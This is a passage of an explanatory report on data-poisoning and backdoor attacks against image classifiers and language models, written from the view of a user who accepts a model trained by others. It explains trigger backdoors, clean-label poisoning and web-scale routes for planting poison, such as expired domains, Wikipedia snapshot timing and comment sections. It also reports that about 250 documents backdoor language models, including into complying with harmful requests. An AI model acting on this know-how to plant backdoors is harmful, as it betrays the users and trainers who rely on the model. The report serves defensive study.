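# Judging a model when an attacker may have poisoned its training data but did not control its training

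## The user, the trainer, the data supplier and the acceptance test

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. This is awkward for anyone who receives a model that somebody else trained, because they may never see the data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the ordinary position of many organisations, which buy models from vendors, download them from public repositories or adapt a model that someone else built, often with little or no view of the original training data. It is the final report of a programme on hidden manipulation of models run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

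Such an organisation can still test the model it receives by running it on examples with known answers and counting the correct responses. To understand what can be learned about poisoning from this count, we need some idea of how a model produces its answers.

### How a model learns from examples

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. A training program, rather than a person, normally sets the weights.

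The program starts from a training set, a collection of labeled inputs, here images. The network's weights are more or less arbitrary at first, and its answers are worthless. The program runs a batch of images through the network, compares the answers with the labels, and computes a number called the loss, which is larger the further the answers are from the labels. It then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. After many thousands of rounds, the network labels most of the training images correctly.

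Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019), in *BadNets*, an early and much-cited study of backdoors in image classifiers, state the aim as a minimisation. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

total loss(w) = Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ, w), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th training input, zᵢ is its label, F(xᵢ, w) is the network's output for that input, and L measures the distance between output and label. In practice, trainers cannot find the true minimum, so they use computationally intensive procedures that come close enough.

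The training loss has no term for where an example came from or whether its label is true. An image with a false label changes the weights by the same mechanism as one with a true label. If several hundred images share an unusual visible feature and the same false label, the training program can lower the loss by finding weights that connect the feature to the label, and nothing in the procedure treats this as an error.

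### Held-out examples and the acceptance test

A network with enough weights can fit its training images closely and still do badly on new ones, because it has in effect memorised particular pictures. A score on the training images is therefore poor evidence of how the model will perform in use. The standard remedy is to keep some labelled examples away from training and to measure accuracy on those. This is the validation set. (Many textbooks use that name for the examples on which a trainer tunes settings, and call the final, untouched collection the test set. A user who tunes nothing can ignore the difference.)

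In an acceptance test, the user sets a target accuracy, runs the delivered model on the validation set, and accepts the model if its score reaches the target. The user in Gu and colleagues' account follows the same rule. The rule is sensible for the failures that commercial buyers ordinarily worry about. A model will usually score low if the contractor stopped training too early, used badly labelled data throughout, or fitted the model to the wrong kind of picture.

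The rule assumes that the validation examples resemble the inputs the model will receive later. That is reasonable when those inputs come from the world at large, but much less safe when someone with an interest in the outcome can choose a few of them.

### Who controls what

Gu and colleagues describe two parties, a user who wants a model and a trainer who produces it. An account of poisoning needs a third, the data supplier, because trainers seldom make all their own examples. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Data Security for Machine Learning*, that people who build training sets collect material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. An outsider can leave corrupted files online for a program to collect, or send samples directly to whoever assembles the data. The supplier may be a company under contract, a stranger with a website or a dishonest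 member of the trainer's own collection team.

An attacker's powers depend heavily on which of these positions they occupy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by capabilities such as control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code. The table applies that idea to the attackers a user might face.

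| The attacker is | Training examples | Training code and settings | Finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data supplier | Controls its own contribution | No control | Influences them only through what the model learns |
| The trainer | Controls all of them | Full control | Full control |
| Someone who edits the weights after training | No control | No control | Full control |

From here on, this report covers the first row, with a hostile supplier and an honest trainer. The two rows are easy to confuse because many well-known experiments belong to the second. Gu and colleagues, for example, let their malicious trainer add poisoned examples, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. They mostly used poisoned examples, which makes the work look like a supplier's attack. But in some of their runs on handwritten digits, they had to change the learning rate and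 batch size to get the training error to settle. A supplier can't change the trainer's settings and try again if the poison fails.

Some attackers have powers that a data supplier lacks. Someone who can tamper with the weights does not need poisoned data, which is why Reese and colleagues list weight poisoning separately from data poisoning. They also list attacks that build the malicious behaviour into the architecture. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) studies an attacker who changes the training code, possibly through a software library that the trainer uses in good faith.

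Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied the weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data and could only add a small number of examples. The attack still produced working backdoors in face-recognition systems. *TraceGuard* (2026), a proposal for filtering poisoned image-and-text data, also assumes an attacker who acts only through the training data and cannot alter the training procedure or tamper with the model afterwards. Its defender is the trainer, who has the whole dataset and the computing power to go through it, whereas a user who receives only the finished model has no training data to inspect.

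The trainer's honesty is an assumption that the user cannot confirm by looking at the weights. The assumption is modest because it only requires the trainer to follow the agreed procedure and not tamper with the result. An honest trainer may still not know that some of the images are hostile.

### Poisoned examples, backdoors and triggers

A poisoned example is a training example that the attacker added or altered. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training set, which *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls a "pollution rate". An attacker can poison data for several purposes, such as lowering a model's overall accuracy or changing its answer on one chosen input, but the main concern for a user who relies on an acceptance test is the backdoor.

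A backdoor is a learned behaviour, chosen by the attacker, that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Chen and colleagues take the word from software, where a backdoor is hidden code that admits anyone with a secret password and changes nothing for other users. In a backdoored network, the behaviour sits in the same weights that do the legitimate work, so there is no separate piece of code for an inspector to find and delete. Some authors, including Reese and colleagues, call a backdoor a "trojan".

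Triggers can be quite ordinary. Chen and colleagues used a pair of reading glasses, and anyone who wore them in front of the camera could pass for a person the attacker had picked. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored model classified a stop sign with the square at the bottom as a speed-limit sign.

Strange errors can have causes other than a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that when a network keeps getting one category wrong, it can be hard to tell sabotage from bad training. Attackers can also fool a model with no backdoor by using an adversarial example, an input crafted against the finished network. A backdoor, by contrast, is planted during training, and the attacker can use it later only if they have some way to place the trigger in front of the working model. If the model uses a camera that views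 public roads, a sticker may be enough.

Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. In the yellow-square experiment, average clean accuracy was 90.0% for the honestly trained model and 89.3% for the backdoored one. The backdoored model's attack success rate on stop signs was 90.3%. The two measures use different sets of images, and neither can be calculated from the other.

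A researcher who planted the backdoor has the trigger, so they can report both the model's accuracy on clean data and how often the attack succeeds. A user normally has only the accuracy on clean data. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way of cleaning poisoned training sets, points out that monitoring overall accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, because clean test data do not contain the trigger.

The user may have white-box access to the model, which is more useful than a score. White-box access here means having the model's weights and architecture, not just being able to send it inputs and read its answers. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy uses the term more broadly, for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A user can have the weights without knowing anything about the data used to train them.

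### A road-sign classifier that passes

Suppose a firm orders a classifier that sorts photographs of road signs into 10 classes. An honest contractor trains it on 50,000 images from several suppliers. One supplier is hostile and has planted 500 poisoned images in this training set, a poison rate of 1%. Neither the firm nor the contractor knows this.

The firm receives the model's weights on delivery, so it has white-box access. It also has 1,000 checked images, 100 for each class, that were not used in training. The contractor keeps the 50,000 training images. These resources are fairly typical. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and safeguards, defences that start after training use white-box access and a small clean set of examples.

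The firm has set its target accuracy at 95%. Both the scale and the target are ordinary by research standards. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, also has 10 classes and 50,000 training images. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, reports clean accuracies between about 92% and 97% for four models trained normally on CIFAR-10. Road signs are a different task, so the comparison shows only that the firm's numbers are plausible.

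The firm runs the model on its 1,000 images. The model gets 962 right, or 96.2%, and passes, since the threshold is 950.

| | In the example |
|---|---|
| Classes | 10 |
| Training images | 50,000, from several suppliers |
| Poisoned images | 500 (1%), unknown to the firm |
| What the firm holds | The weights and 1,000 checked images (100 per class) |
| Target accuracy | 95% |
| Result | 962 of 1,000 correct: the model passes |

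The table does not include the attack success rate, and the firm has no direct way to measure it. The 500 poisoned images may have produced a reliable backdoor, one that works only occasionally, or none at all. If every supplier had been honest, the contractor might still have delivered a model that got 962 images right, and the firm would have recorded the same test result.

The firm now has to decide whether to put the classifier into service. The classifier scored above the firm's target, and the firm can examine its weights. The firm trusts its contractor but has never met the suppliers the contractor relied on. What can it conclude from the passing score?

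## Describing what an attacker who supplies only data can do

The answer depends on what the hostile supplier could have done with its 500 images. Security engineers record this in a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can control. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An attacker who supplies only data has few capabilities: control over labels, the number of examples and their place in the training order. The threat model therefore has six entries, which are the stage of learning, the attacker's goals, the attacker's knowledge and these three capabilities.

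### The attacker's half of the threat model

| Line | What to write down | A possible entry for the sign supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The behaviour the attacker wants, and the inputs it applies to | Any sign with a certain sticker comes out as "speed limit" |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows of the model, the other training data and the training recipe | The ten classes and its own images, nothing else |
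| Labels | Who decides the label of each example | The supplier labels its own images |
| Number | How many examples the attacker can add or alter | 500 of 50,000 |
| Placement | Whether the attacker can choose when in training an example appears | No, because the contractor shuffles the images |
| Stage | Which round of training the examples enter | The only round, from arbitrary starting weights |

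The firm does not know whether any supplier is hostile, so it has no evidence for filling in this table. It has to write one for each attacker it considers plausible, and a defence that works against one attacker may do nothing against another.

The goal line needs a behaviour and a set of inputs because the usual one-word descriptions are ambiguous. *SAGE* uses "targeted" for any attack that makes a model get specific test inputs wrong, and Chen and colleagues call their backdoors targeted. Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for attacks on a few chosen inputs and list backdoors separately. They also group attacks more broadly by the attacker's goal: making the model useless (an availability breakdown), making it give answers that suit the attacker (an integrity violation) or extracting private information (a privacy compromise). Poisoning can serve the privacy goal too. In *Loss Landscape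 Poisoning* (2026), the attacker contributes a few training samples so that later queries to the finished model will reveal other people's private records.

An attacker's knowledge is separate from its control over training, and published attackers vary enormously in how much they know. Chen and colleagues' attacker knew almost nothing. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), the attacker knows which family of models the trainer will use, but not the training procedure, the loss or the weights. The attacker in *TraceGuard* knows the architecture, the data sources and every detail of the filter it must get past. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes the attacker knows the weights at each step of training, a worst case adopted for the sake of a proof, since no data supplier would have that knowledge.

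A supplier who knows the learning rate still can't set it, but can use that knowledge to test an attack in advance. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can run experiments on it. Training procedures are often public, so a user loses little by assuming that the attacker knows the one used for the model.

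Which attacks are possible often depends on who assigns the labels. If the contractor's own staff label every image, the supplier can send a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it, but cannot label it "speed limit". Vassilev and colleagues call this restriction a "label limit" and give the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared service but outside antivirus tools assign the labels.

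The overall poison rate can understate the attacker's share of a single class. The supplier's 500 images are 1% of the training set, but if they are all labelled "speed limit" and the ten classes are of equal size, they are also 10% of the images with that label. It also matters whether the attacker adds examples, as Chen and colleagues' attacker did, or replaces existing ones. The attacker in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) overwrites a random fraction of a public dataset, but a supplier can overwrite examples only in its own share.

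An attacker who supplies only data can't control which batches the poisoned examples land in, and this rules out some published attacks. A trainer normally shuffles the examples and feeds them to the network in small batches. With batches of 100, the 500 poisoned images would average one per batch, and more than a third of the batches would contain none. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that a rival attack needs poison to fill at least 12.5% of every batch. To use it, the attacker would have to supply at least 6,250 of the firm's 50,000 images and have some way to spread them evenly across the batches.

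The training stage matters most for language models, which are trained in several rounds. Pretraining uses vast amounts of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share. A further round may use preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers. These marks are the labels, so a dishonest rater can poison the set without writing any text. The pretraining attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) is in a weaker position, as an ordinary web user who publishes pages without knowing or controlling which ones a trainer will collect.

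### What this attacker cannot do

The supplier cannot control training settings such as the loss, the learning rate, the order of the examples and the random seed, a number that fixes the shuffle and the starting weights. The supplier also cannot read the finished weights or confirm, before the firm deploys the model, that the poison worked.

The attack must therefore be something that a model learns through honest training, on a run that the attacker never sees. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, defines data poisoning as manipulating data so that standard training inadvertently pursues the attacker's objective. Learning the poison has to lower the loss that the contractor picked, on the contractor's architecture, after any random cropping, flipping and shuffling. Unlike a dishonest trainer, the hostile supplier can't hide things in the model that an honest procedure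 would be very unlikely to arrive at. Everything the supplier did is in the 50,000 images that the contractor keeps.

The lack of feedback makes the supplier's attack harder. Vassilev and colleagues describe three attacks outside the laboratory, on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. All three systems kept learning from new input while in use, so the attackers could observe them and adapt their material. The contractor, by contrast, trains the sign classifier once. The supplier can rehearse on a stand-in model, but Goldblum and colleagues report that one family of attacks proved brittle when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture and settings. The supplier can try the trigger once the classifier is in use, but can then adjust the poison only if the contractor buys more images for the next version.

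### The kinds of poisoning and their official names

| What goes wrong | Name in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy | Needs false labels? | Needs a trigger in later inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the trigger get the attacker's label | Backdoor poisoning | Yes, in the basic form | Yes |
| The same, though every training label is correct | Clean-label backdoor | No | Yes |
| One or a few chosen inputs get the wrong label | Targeted poisoning | No, though they make it easier | No |
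| Accuracy falls on inputs in general | Availability poisoning | No, though many attacks use them | No |
| A language model repeats a planted claim | No separate name | Does not apply | No |

Vassilev and colleagues also give each attack a code, but the names are safer to cite because NIST has flagged an error on one page of the index of codes. The last column is relevant to how the attacker would use the result, since an attacker who doesn't need to place a trigger can do all the work at training time.

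### Backdoors with false labels

In the simplest backdoor, the supplier photographs signs of several kinds with the same sticker and labels them all "speed limit". Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, divide the training loss into two parts to explain why a network learns from this. In simplified notation:

total loss(w) = Σ L(F(xᵢ, w), zᵢ) + Σ L(F(x̃ⱼ, w), t)

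The first sum, which Liu and colleagues call the clean loss, runs over the clean examples. The second, the attack loss, runs over the poisoned examples, where x̃ⱼ is an image with the trigger and t is the label the attacker wants.

Early in training, the network gets most of the 500 poisoned images wrong, and each error adds to the loss. The program could lower the attack loss by memorising the images one at a time, but a change that fixes one photograph of a stop sign does little for a photograph of a yield sign in different light. A change that makes the network respond to the sticker helps with all 500 at once, because the sticker looks much the same in each image and perfectly predicts the label in the training data.

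Because the clean images contain no sticker, a response to the sticker barely affects the clean loss, so the program can reduce both sums together. Liu and colleagues say backdoors succeed for this reason and because large networks have capacity to spare for both tasks.

Some indirect evidence supports the shortcut account. One detection method that Liu and colleagues used picks out the examples with the lowest loss early in training. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it came close to the best possible result against most of the attacks they tried, but did less well against one designed to escape detection. This is roughly what one would expect if networks usually learn a trigger faster than they learn the real categories. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature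 of the data.

### Chen and colleagues' weak attacker

Chen and colleagues asked in 2017 whether an attacker who knew almost nothing could plant such a backdoor. They trained a face-recognition network from scratch, using a collection of about 600,000 video stills of 1,283 people. They divided the collection into separate parts for training, testing and making poison, so the attacker never saw a training image. Without poison, the network's accuracy was 97.83%. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the attacker's label with more than 85% confidence.

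| Trigger | Poison count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One particular photograph, with slight noise | 5 | 100% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium or large | 57 | Over 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, large | 57 | 7.25% |
| Black-framed glasses, medium | 115 | 22.13% |
| A random pattern over the whole picture | 115 | 97.43% |

The attack with five images lets only one photograph and close copies of it pass for somebody else. A trigger that works on any face took more images. In the rows with glasses, the attacker made the glasses faint in the training images, where a reviewer might notice them, and fully visible at the time of the attack. Clean accuracy in those runs stayed between 97.5% and 98%.

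The 7.25% result matters as much as the successes. Both kinds of glasses went into the data by the same method, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses did better because they cover more of the area around the eyes, which makes the association easier to learn. With 577 poisoned images, every pair of glasses they tried passed 90%. A researcher who sees 7.25% can add more images and retrain the model, but a real supplier would have delivered its 57 images without knowing that the attack had failed.

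Real glasses worn in front of a camera fooled the network less reliably than digital ones. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, two of the five volunteers fooled the network in every photograph. The other three did not fool it in every photograph even with 200 poisoned images.

The trainer drew 90 images of each person in every pass through the data, so the poison's share of one person's images mattered, not its share of all 600,000. The average person had fewer than 500 images, so adding 57 poisoned ones would make the poison more than a tenth of the images under that name. The attacker's source images also came from the same collection as the training set, with the faces already aligned in the same way. An outsider might not be able to obtain images that match so closely.

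Clean pretraining gave only inconsistent protection. When Chen and colleagues retrained just the last layer of a network that had already learned from clean faces, one pattern needed 1,154 poisoned images to succeed more than 90% of the time, while another worked almost perfectly with 11. These figures are now mainly of historical interest and give little indication of how much poison a modern language model would need.

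### Backdoors with correct labels

Even if the contractor labels every image itself, the supplier can send photographs of real speed-limit signs with the sticker on them. The labels will all be correct, so a reviewer who checks only labels will find no errors.

The attack is difficult because the sign itself already predicts the label, so learning the sticker does little to lower the loss. The loss on the poisoned images soon becomes small, and small losses lead to small changes in the weights. A clean-label backdoor works best when the ordinary features of the poisoned images are less useful than usual for predicting the label, so that relying on the trigger still lowers the loss.

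Vassilev and colleagues say that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones, though they consider the clean-label attacker more realistic. When Liu and colleagues ran a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, they poisoned a quarter of the images in the target class. They were following the original attack's configuration, so a smaller number might have worked. A quarter of the firm's speed-limit class would be 1,250 images, far more than this supplier's 500. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the attack on a harder dataset with 200 classes, so they left it out of their tests there.

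The trigger can be less conspicuous than a sticker. Vassilev and colleagues mention a clean-label attack that uses natural-looking reflections. They also describe clean-label attacks on malware detectors, where the attacker cannot control the labels.

### One chosen input and no trigger

Shafahi and colleagues studied an attacker who cannot place a trigger and wants the model to misclassify one particular input, known in advance. They give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's message, but can send other mail that the filter will learn from.

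Shafahi and colleagues attacked image classifiers. The earlier layers of these networks reduce a picture to a list of numbers called features (2,048 of them in one network), and the last layer classifies the picture from those features. Pictures with similar features tend to get the same label, even if they look different to a person. The poisoned images looked like ordinary members of one class, such as frogs, but their features nearly matched those of a chosen target, such as a particular photograph of an airplane. A reviewer would correctly label the poisoned images "frog". Training on them then pushes the network to treat that region of feature space as frogs, so it may also classify the unaltered airplane photograph as a frog.

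How well this works depends on how much of the network the trainer retrains. Shafahi and colleagues first retrained only the last layer of a network, with its features frozen, to tell dogs from fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target and a single poisoned image, and it succeeded every time. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. With the features fixed, the network could fit the poisoned image only by moving the boundary between dogs and fish, which turned by 23 degrees on average. This setting favored the attacker because the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image exactly. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

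When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of the network, a single poisoned image failed. The earlier layers adjusted until the poisoned frog image had frog-like features again, and the network still classified the target airplane as an airplane. Honest training had in effect repaired the flaw that the attacker was relying on. The attack needed about 50 varied images, each with a faint trace of the target picture. It then succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisoned images were dogs. With frogs and airplanes, it succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the airplanes that the network was least sure of to begin with.

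These results come from a small network with a clean accuracy of 74.5%, retrained from weights it had already learned. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks that the victim trains from scratch. The attacker in *Poison Frogs!* also knew the network and its weights, though not its training data. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) presents poison that works on networks the attacker has not seen. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the *MetaPoison* method also worked on a commercial Google service that trains models for customers. A user therefore can't dismiss this attack just because the supplier doesn't know the contractor's network.

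An attacker can also target a whole group of inputs, which Vassilev and colleagues call subpopulation poisoning. In the firm's case, the group might be every sign with snow on it. The attacker needs to know little about the model, but needs more poisoned examples for a larger group.

### Lower accuracy across the board

The oldest poisoning attacks were meant to make a system useless. Vassilev and colleagues describe one against an early spam filter. The attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages.

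False labels can do similar damage to an image classifier. If the supplier labels plain stop signs "speed limit", with no sticker, the poisoned images look just like clean ones with the correct label. The two sums in the loss conflict, because a change that lowers the attack loss raises the clean loss. An attacker who mislabels examples at random may need to mislabel a large share of the training set. More careful attacks can change less of it. Shafahi and colleagues cite one study in which changes to 3% of the training data reduced test accuracy by 11%, even against strong defences.

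The acceptance test is well suited to detecting this kind of attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that a general loss of accuracy usually shows up in standard performance measures. A classifier that had lost 11 points would have fallen well short of the firm's 95% target.

### Planted claims in language models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of its training text, so the text supplies both the input and the correct answer. An attacker who publishes many pages claiming that a product is dangerous supplies many examples in which that claim is the correct answer. Training lowers the loss on these examples by making the model more likely to produce the claim. The attack needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the product may get the claim in reply.

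*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* lists specific claims, narratives and recommendations among the outputs an attacker might want from a model. An attacker may also want to stop a model from giving useful information on a topic, for instance by making it answer certain phrases with nonsense. Such attacks are harder to measure than one that makes a model mislabel a road sign. Fendley and colleagues point out that the behaviour planted in a language model can be a concept, such as an insult, rather than a fixed string of words. Somebody then has to judge whether each answer expresses that concept. A planted claim can also be hard to tell from an honest mistake, since the web contains many sincere errors that reach the model by the same route.

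### When "poisoning" includes control of the training

Papers on these attacks use the word "poisoning" loosely. Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers use it only for changes to the training data, while others include changes to the training procedure and have the attacker hand over a finished model. They call changes to the data "data poisoning" and changes to the procedure "model poisoning". *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) uses the broad sense, in which the attacker nearly always modifies the data and sometimes controls part or all of the training.

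Readers can often tell whether an attack requires control of training by looking at what the victim receives. If the victim receives examples and trains on them by its own procedure, an attacker who supplies only data can carry out the attack. If the victim receives weights, such an attacker usually can't. The presence of poisoned examples is a less useful sign, because an attacker who runs the training can alter the data too. An extra term in the loss function also shows that the attacker controls training, as does a requirement that poison fill a fixed part of each batch. It also helps to check the experimental settings for adjustments like those Gu and colleagues made to the learning rate.

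*Loss Landscape Poisoning* makes the check easy by describing its attackers separately. Its direct model poisoner can change the loss function and add samples. Its data poisoner contributes a small set of samples and never touches the training pipeline, the loss or the weights. The firm could learn something about the harm a dishonest contractor could do from a success rate for the direct model poisoner, but it should not apply that rate to a supplier.

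## Estimating whether poison gets in and how much is enough

A hostile supplier who could in principle plant a backdoor may still fail because too little poison reaches the model. To judge the danger, a user needs to estimate the chance, p, that a planted example ends up in the training set, and the number, k, of poisoned examples the model has to train on before it learns the attacker's behaviour. The attacker then has to plant about k/p examples.

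The chance p varies widely between attackers. A paid supplier's p is close to 1, because the road-sign contractor buys images to train on them. Someone who posts text on other people's websites, hoping a trainer will collect it, may have a p of about one in a thousand.

### Planting examples on the open web

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, described two attacks on data from the web. In one, the attacker replaces pictures after a collection is published. Publishers of large image collections often distributed only a list of web addresses and captions, and left each trainer to download the pictures. Some of the addresses were on domains that had expired. An attacker could buy one of these domains and put a new picture at the old address, and anyone who downloaded the collection afterwards would get the new picture with the old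 caption. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images, for $60.

Their other attack relied on timing. Trainers usually take Wikipedia's text from snapshots made on a predictable schedule. An attacker who edits a page just before the snapshot gets false text into the copy, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

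They also proposed that publishers issue a checksum for each picture, so that a trainer can tell if the file has changed, and that Wikipedia make the timing of its snapshots harder to predict. Wikipedia is in any case a small part of a modern training set. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of pretraining text. The earlier work also did not check whether the poison would survive the cleaning done before training, which removes most web pages.

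*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines poisoning through the comment sections under articles and blog posts, a route that covers far more of the web. The researchers broke p into three steps and measured each one.

| Step | How the researchers measured it | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | Scan of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 3.4% |
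| The comment survives conversion to plain text | Test comments, 37.5 words long on average, put in place of real ones in saved pages | 71.9% |
| The page survives filtering | Dolma 3's filters for form, language and quality | 5.5% |

Multiplying these gives p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. The researchers allow for worse odds and give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

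The figure of 190,000 assumes that the attacker tries pages at random, including the 96.6% with no comments. An attacker who looked for comment sections first would need only about 6,300 successful posts. But in a separate count of pages with comments, at most 23% accepted posts without an account. If that share holds generally, the attacker would have to try about 820,000 random pages. Nobody tested this on live websites, where it could have harmed owners and readers. The researchers posted only to local copies of WordPress, the most common platform, with its default settings, so moderators and spam filters could reduce p further. They also measured survival through only one open set of filters, and a commercial trainer's may be stricter or looser.

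A comment's wording had little effect on whether it survived filtering. The filters judge whole pages, and pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but survival did not rise significantly.

Another route, advertising, failed, even though anyone can pay to place text on thousands of sites. The researchers found more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, but no text advertisements. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders that a browser would fill only when a reader opened the page. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but usually inside a frame that hides its contents from the surrounding page. The little text that a crawler could read came from the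 advertising networks' own software.

The form of the poison matters more if the trainer has a language model rewrite web text before training, as some now do. In a test with GPT-4o-mini as the rewriter, false claims in ordinary prose survived in 65.3% of documents, while random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2%. Harmful answers attached to a trigger often survived, but the trigger, which a backdoor needs, survived in only 6.7% of documents.

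The researchers then trained models on poisoned text to measure the comments' effect. The comments favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers tested which of two answers, identical except for the company, the model assigned the higher probability. The table shows the shift towards the favoured company, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size. It gives the amount of poison as a share of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. "Tuned" models had further training on clean examples of good answers.

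| Poison, share of tokens | 65M parameters | 65M, tuned | 1.3B parameters | 1.3B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Planted comments clearly changed the untuned models. In the larger model, tuning removed most of the effect. Shifts of two or three points are weak evidence that any of it remained, because there were only 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies. The models are small by current standards.

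### How many documents a language model needs

The target of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers ran every combination three times.

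Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The result hardly changed even though the poison rate was more than 20 times lower for the larger model. The backdoor also tended to appear at a similar point in training, once each model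 had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

The researchers then tried a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success much better than the rate did. The main exception was that each poisoned example became less effective when many were packed into the same batch. Packing them together reduces the number of separate weight updates on poisoned data, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of these updates. One poisoned version of Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests, so such tests would not have alerted a user to the poisoning.

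Fine-tuning gave the same pattern with smaller numbers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, a few of which taught it to answer in German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in all three cases. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the backdoor was compliance with harmful requests, and the researchers fitted this curve to the results:

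attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × N^(−0.86^k)

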